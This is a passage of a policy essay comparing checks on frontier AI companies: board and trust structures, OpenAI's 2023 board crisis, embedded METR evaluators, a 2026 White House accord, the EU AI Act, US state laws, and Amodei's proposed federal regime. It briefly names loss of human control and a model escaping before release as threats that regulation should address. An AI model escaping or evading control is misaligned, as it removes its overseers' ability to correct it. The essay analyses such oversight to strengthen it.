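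The trust does not run the company day to day, so it probably depends on directors and staff to tell it about a dangerous model. The public has no say in choosing the trustees or the standards they apply. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the trust may hold executives to the company's mission, but outsiders cannot contest what that mission requires. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the industry should explore mechanisms that go further.

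### How OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and tried to use it. On November 17, 2023, four directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company removed Altman, saying little more than that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors were giving up their seats.

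The OpenAI board's legal power was not in doubt, but it could not run the company without staff or money. Rulers also depend on other people's cooperation, which usually restrains them. At OpenAI, the board's dependence instead protected the chief executive it was supposed to restrain. Employees had a financial reason to want him back, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Many may also have sincerely believed that the board was wrong, and it said little to change their minds. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

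The directors were also poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of those who left, later said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints all the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. On paper this is a stronger check than Anthropic's trust, which appoints only a majority of the board and has no such committee. But when OpenAI's new structure took effect in October 2025, Altman and nearly all the Foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI about safety and the nonprofit's control, so they have grounds to object if the company weakens the arrangement.

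### Evaluators, a waiting period and the White House accord

A board needs better sources of information about its own company's products than Twitter. In October 2026 Anthropic gave office space to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, along with roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

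This gives outsiders information that the company did not select, and a way to tell when it is withholding something. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, has a lower tier of access and needs permission to publish. Earlier in the month, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

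Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each METR evaluator. Krell still welcomes the arrangement, but thinks the company should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

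Hiring more reviewers would not remove the bigger difference between METR and bank examiners, which is the examiners' independence and power. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can punish it. Anthropic chose METR, could presumably end the arrangement, and does not have to stop training a model even if METR thinks it is dangerous.

Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after a frontier model's training ends before using it to make the next generation more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the model first. During that time, the company may still use the model for safety and security research if it judges this safe. But Anthropic decides which models the rule covers and whether they are safe to use, and it can drop the rule, as it dropped its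 promise to pause.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The accord also includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026).

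The accord extends some form of outside review to companies that had been less open than Anthropic. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The auditors report to the company's board, not to the public.

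Trump's signature does little to add a democratic mandate, because signing gave him no power to stop a release and Congress did not vote on the text. A company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which may be a serious threat but is unpredictable.

### What the law can already stop

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives public officials more power than any of these promises. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on developers of the most capable ones, who must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer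 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can challenge the Commission in court, and only the EU's legislators can repeal its powers. But the Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it, and its strongest powers apply to models on the European market. It has much less power over a company that trains a dangerous model in California and uses it only internally, or one that stops selling in Europe.

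American states mostly require openness from developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties, and an Illinois law also requires audits. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three.

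These laws give officials and the public information they can use, but they do not create a regulator that must approve a model before release. The penalties are also small for companies this large. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, an amount Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure about every half hour in the first half of 2026. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably worry such a company more than the fine does.

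State legislatures can repeal their own laws, and Congress can override them. In the framework it published in June, Amodei's company, Anthropic, opposes a federal override unless Congress enacts a safety law at least as strong as the one the company proposes.

### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 Amodei proposed treating frontier models somewhat like airliners, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. Outside testers would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. It could use this power only for those four dangers, with safeguards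 against political favouritism.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei's November proposals would let the government block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their release. The earlier controls matter because a model could escape or help build a more dangerous successor before any customer sees it. Developers would also lose the sole right to decide whether to train a model, the first of the five decisions that companies now mostly make for themselves.

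Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. According to Mynavi News, a much more capable model would have to wait 60–90 days before it could help improve later ones, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic's own trial of 14 days is less than a quarter as long. Regulators could also stop a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities.

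Compulsory rules would bind a company that refused to follow the others, which Anthropic's own promises cannot do. But in his June essay, Amodei warns that a fixed list of requirements could easily direct 95% of a company's compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little, while missing the biggest risks. Congress may also take years to amend a bad law, while a company can rewrite a bad policy in a week. The best check would be easy to correct but hard for the company to remove. A regulator that could update its tests through a public procedure, within limits set by Congress, might come close to meeting both conditions.

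Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have said AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house, so a law would probably need substantial Republican support.

### Whether incumbents are writing their own rules

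Anthropic wrote a first draft of this law and would be subject to it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei is asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company, and that the proposals have met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Critics of such proposals often suspect that established companies want rules that newcomers cannot afford. A compliance cost of $50 million a year, for example, would take 0.25% of an established company's $20 billion research budget but half of a start-up's $100 million budget. The framework from Amodei's company addresses this concern by exempting such start-ups. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

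That is a good answer for start-ups, but a less good one for a challenger whose budget has just reached $1 billion, because the same $50 million would be 5% of it. The exemption also weakens the law's protection of the public, since a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would escape the rules.

Several of the proposals would restrict Anthropic itself. The 60–90-day wait would bind whichever company had the most advanced model, and Anthropic hopes to be that company. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new rules. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would more likely ask for the opposite on both points. But Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation, the training of one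 model on another's outputs. This could serve security by slowing Chinese rivals, but it would also protect Anthropic's business.

So the charge of self-interest is only partly convincing. It also doesn't show that any of the rules are wrong. An airline may know better than anyone which safety checks work, and a good rule is still good if the airline suggested it.

The better objection is that a developer that writes the first draft can leave things out, and so influence which questions legislators consider, as the example of the citizens' panel and the two weeks of testing showed. In his proposals, Amodei assumes that companies will keep building more powerful models unless regulators find a particular danger. Legislators could instead require developers to prove that a model is safe before they train it, or let a citizens' assembly decide how fast to go. Amodei himself says that tougher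 rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

Legislators can consider such alternatives seriously only if they have advice from people who don't work for the developers. Cohen told Stanton it was important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Without it, a regulator with all the legal powers it needed might still have to ask Anthropic what the test results meant.

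### Spreading capability instead

A president who wanted to control AI companies would be tempted to take over a regulator strong enough to stop any of them. Some people who fear this prefer to spread AI widely, so that no company or government has enough of it to dominate the rest. Competition law can keep one firm from buying up the others. Developers can publish open models, which anyone may download and run. Governments can pay for computers that universities and small companies may use. California's law also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

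Open models are a particularly durable check because nobody can take away a copy that someone already has. A newspaper can run its own copy even if a company cuts off its access or a government bans it from using AI. In Pettit's terms, the doorkeeper can no longer shut the door. The drawback is that nobody can take a copy away from a terrorist either.

A simple model with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose *n* independent groups have a powerful AI system, and the chance that one of them comes to dominate everyone else is 10% divided by *n*, because rivals restrain one another. Suppose also that each group has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with the system, by malice or by accident, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

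| Groups with the system | Chance of domination | Chance of catastrophe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.6% |

Ten groups are much safer than either one or a hundred. When the risks are small, the best number is roughly the square root of the domination risk divided by each group's risk of causing a catastrophe: √(0.10 / 0.001) = 10. If each group had only a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe, the best number would be about 100. The model treats domination and catastrophe as equally bad and assumes that the groups do not collude. It may therefore overstate how much three companies that share investors and chip suppliers would restrain one another.

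How widely a system should be shared therefore depends on what it can do. Software companies can fix a flaw once they know about it, so giving defenders a tool that finds flaws may prevent more attacks than it causes, especially if they get it first. According to the framework from Amodei's company, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Biological weapons are harder to defend against, because attackers have a strong advantage and the human body's weaknesses can't be fixed the way software flaws can. It would be reasonable to share a model that is good at finding software flaws more widely than one that can design biological viruses.

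Access can also spread without anyone publishing a model. Amodei suggests that anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them. A woman disputing an automated demand to repay benefits could then examine her case as thoroughly as the agency had. This would give capable AI to the people who most need protection, and the developer could still block them from using it to design a virus. But if the model ran on the developer's computers, they would depend on the company to keep it available.

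Public compute is unlikely to end the developers' lead, given how much they spend on computing, but it could be more useful for checking their claims. A university with enough machines to repeat a company's safety tests would give a regulator some of the independent expertise Cohen asks for.

A developer that publishes a model reduces its power over its users, but it also decides for everyone else that the extra risk of misuse is worth taking.

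### How the checks compare

The table rates how far each check would help decisions about AI meet Lazar's three standards: good ends (what), fair and open procedures (how), and the right people in charge (who). The ratings are judgements and assume each check works as designed.

| Check | What | How | Who | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Partial: its directors could delay a model | Weak: outsiders cannot contest its standards | Weak: the public has no say in choosing trustees | All seven founders with a shareholder majority |
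| OpenAI Foundation | Partial: it can halt a release, but shares directors with the company | Weak: its oversight is mostly internal | Weak: the public has no say in choosing directors | OpenAI's directors, though two attorneys general could object |
| METR at Anthropic | Partial: it can expose a danger but not stop it | Fairly strong: it can publish and dispute redactions | Weak: Anthropic chose it | Anthropic |
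| 14-day wait | Weak: it is short and covers one use of a model | Weak: Anthropic judges its own compliance | Weak: Anthropic sets the rule | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Partial: it adds auditors but no common tests | Weak: reports go to company boards | Weak: an elected president signed, but companies still decide | Any signatory, for itself |
| EU AI Act | Fairly strong for releases in Europe, weak for training elsewhere | Strong: public rules and courts | Strong for Europeans, weak for others | The EU's legislators |
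| California, New York and Illinois laws | Partial: they reveal dangers but mostly cannot stop them | Fairly strong: public duties and legal penalties | Fairly strong for each state's residents, weak for others | State legislatures or Congress |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | Strong if the regulator has its own experts | Strong if companies and the public can challenge decisions | Fairly strong for Americans, weak for others | Congress |
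| Spreading capability | Depends on how easily people can defend against misuse | Weak: nobody answers for the overall result | Mixed: more people have power, but bystanders did not accept the risk | Nobody, once people have downloaded a model |

The people who know most about a model's dangers mostly lack the power to stop it. METR's evaluators can read Anthropic's internal reports, but the most they can do is publish what they find. The European Commission can take a model off the market, but it sees much less of how the company built it. Both checks would be stronger if they were connected, for example if a regulator had to investigate any serious warning from an evaluator within a fixed time. Amodei's November proposals include both evaluators and a regulator with the power to stop training, so Congress could add such a rule to them.

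Congress would still be acting for Americans, and Buchanan and Keohane worry that democracies tend to disregard foreigners' interests. One remedy they suggest is to publish information that people without an official role can use. A doctor in Nairobi could read METR's report on a model, find that it ignored the risk to hospitals like hers, and say so publicly. Under a procedure that let anyone comment before a regulator decided, American officials would have to answer her objection, although she could not vote in American elections.
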